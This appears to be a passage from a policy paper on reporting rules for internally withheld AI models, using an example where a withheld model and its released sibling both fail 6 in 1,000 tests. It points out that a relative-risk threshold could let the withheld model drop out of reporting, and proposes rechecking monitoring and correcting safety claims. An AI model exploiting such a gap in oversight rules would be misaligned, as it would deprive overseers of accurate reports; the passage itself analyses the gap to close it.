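Delaney and colleagues would cover an internal system only if it posed a higher risk than any system the developer had released. That limit could fail in this example. Suppose the new test shows that the sibling also fails 6 times in 1,000. If the withheld model is no more capable than the sibling and has the same safeguards, it may no longer count as riskier than a released model. The reporting rules would then stop covering it just as the developer learned that both files were wrong.

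A better question is who still relies on the claim. For a stored model, that is mainly the security staff, and for a deleted one, it is anyone using documents that reuse its findings. In the example, most of the work on 20 April would be applying the new scoring to the sibling's 1,000 stored runs, rechecking the monitoring, and correcting the same claim in two files.
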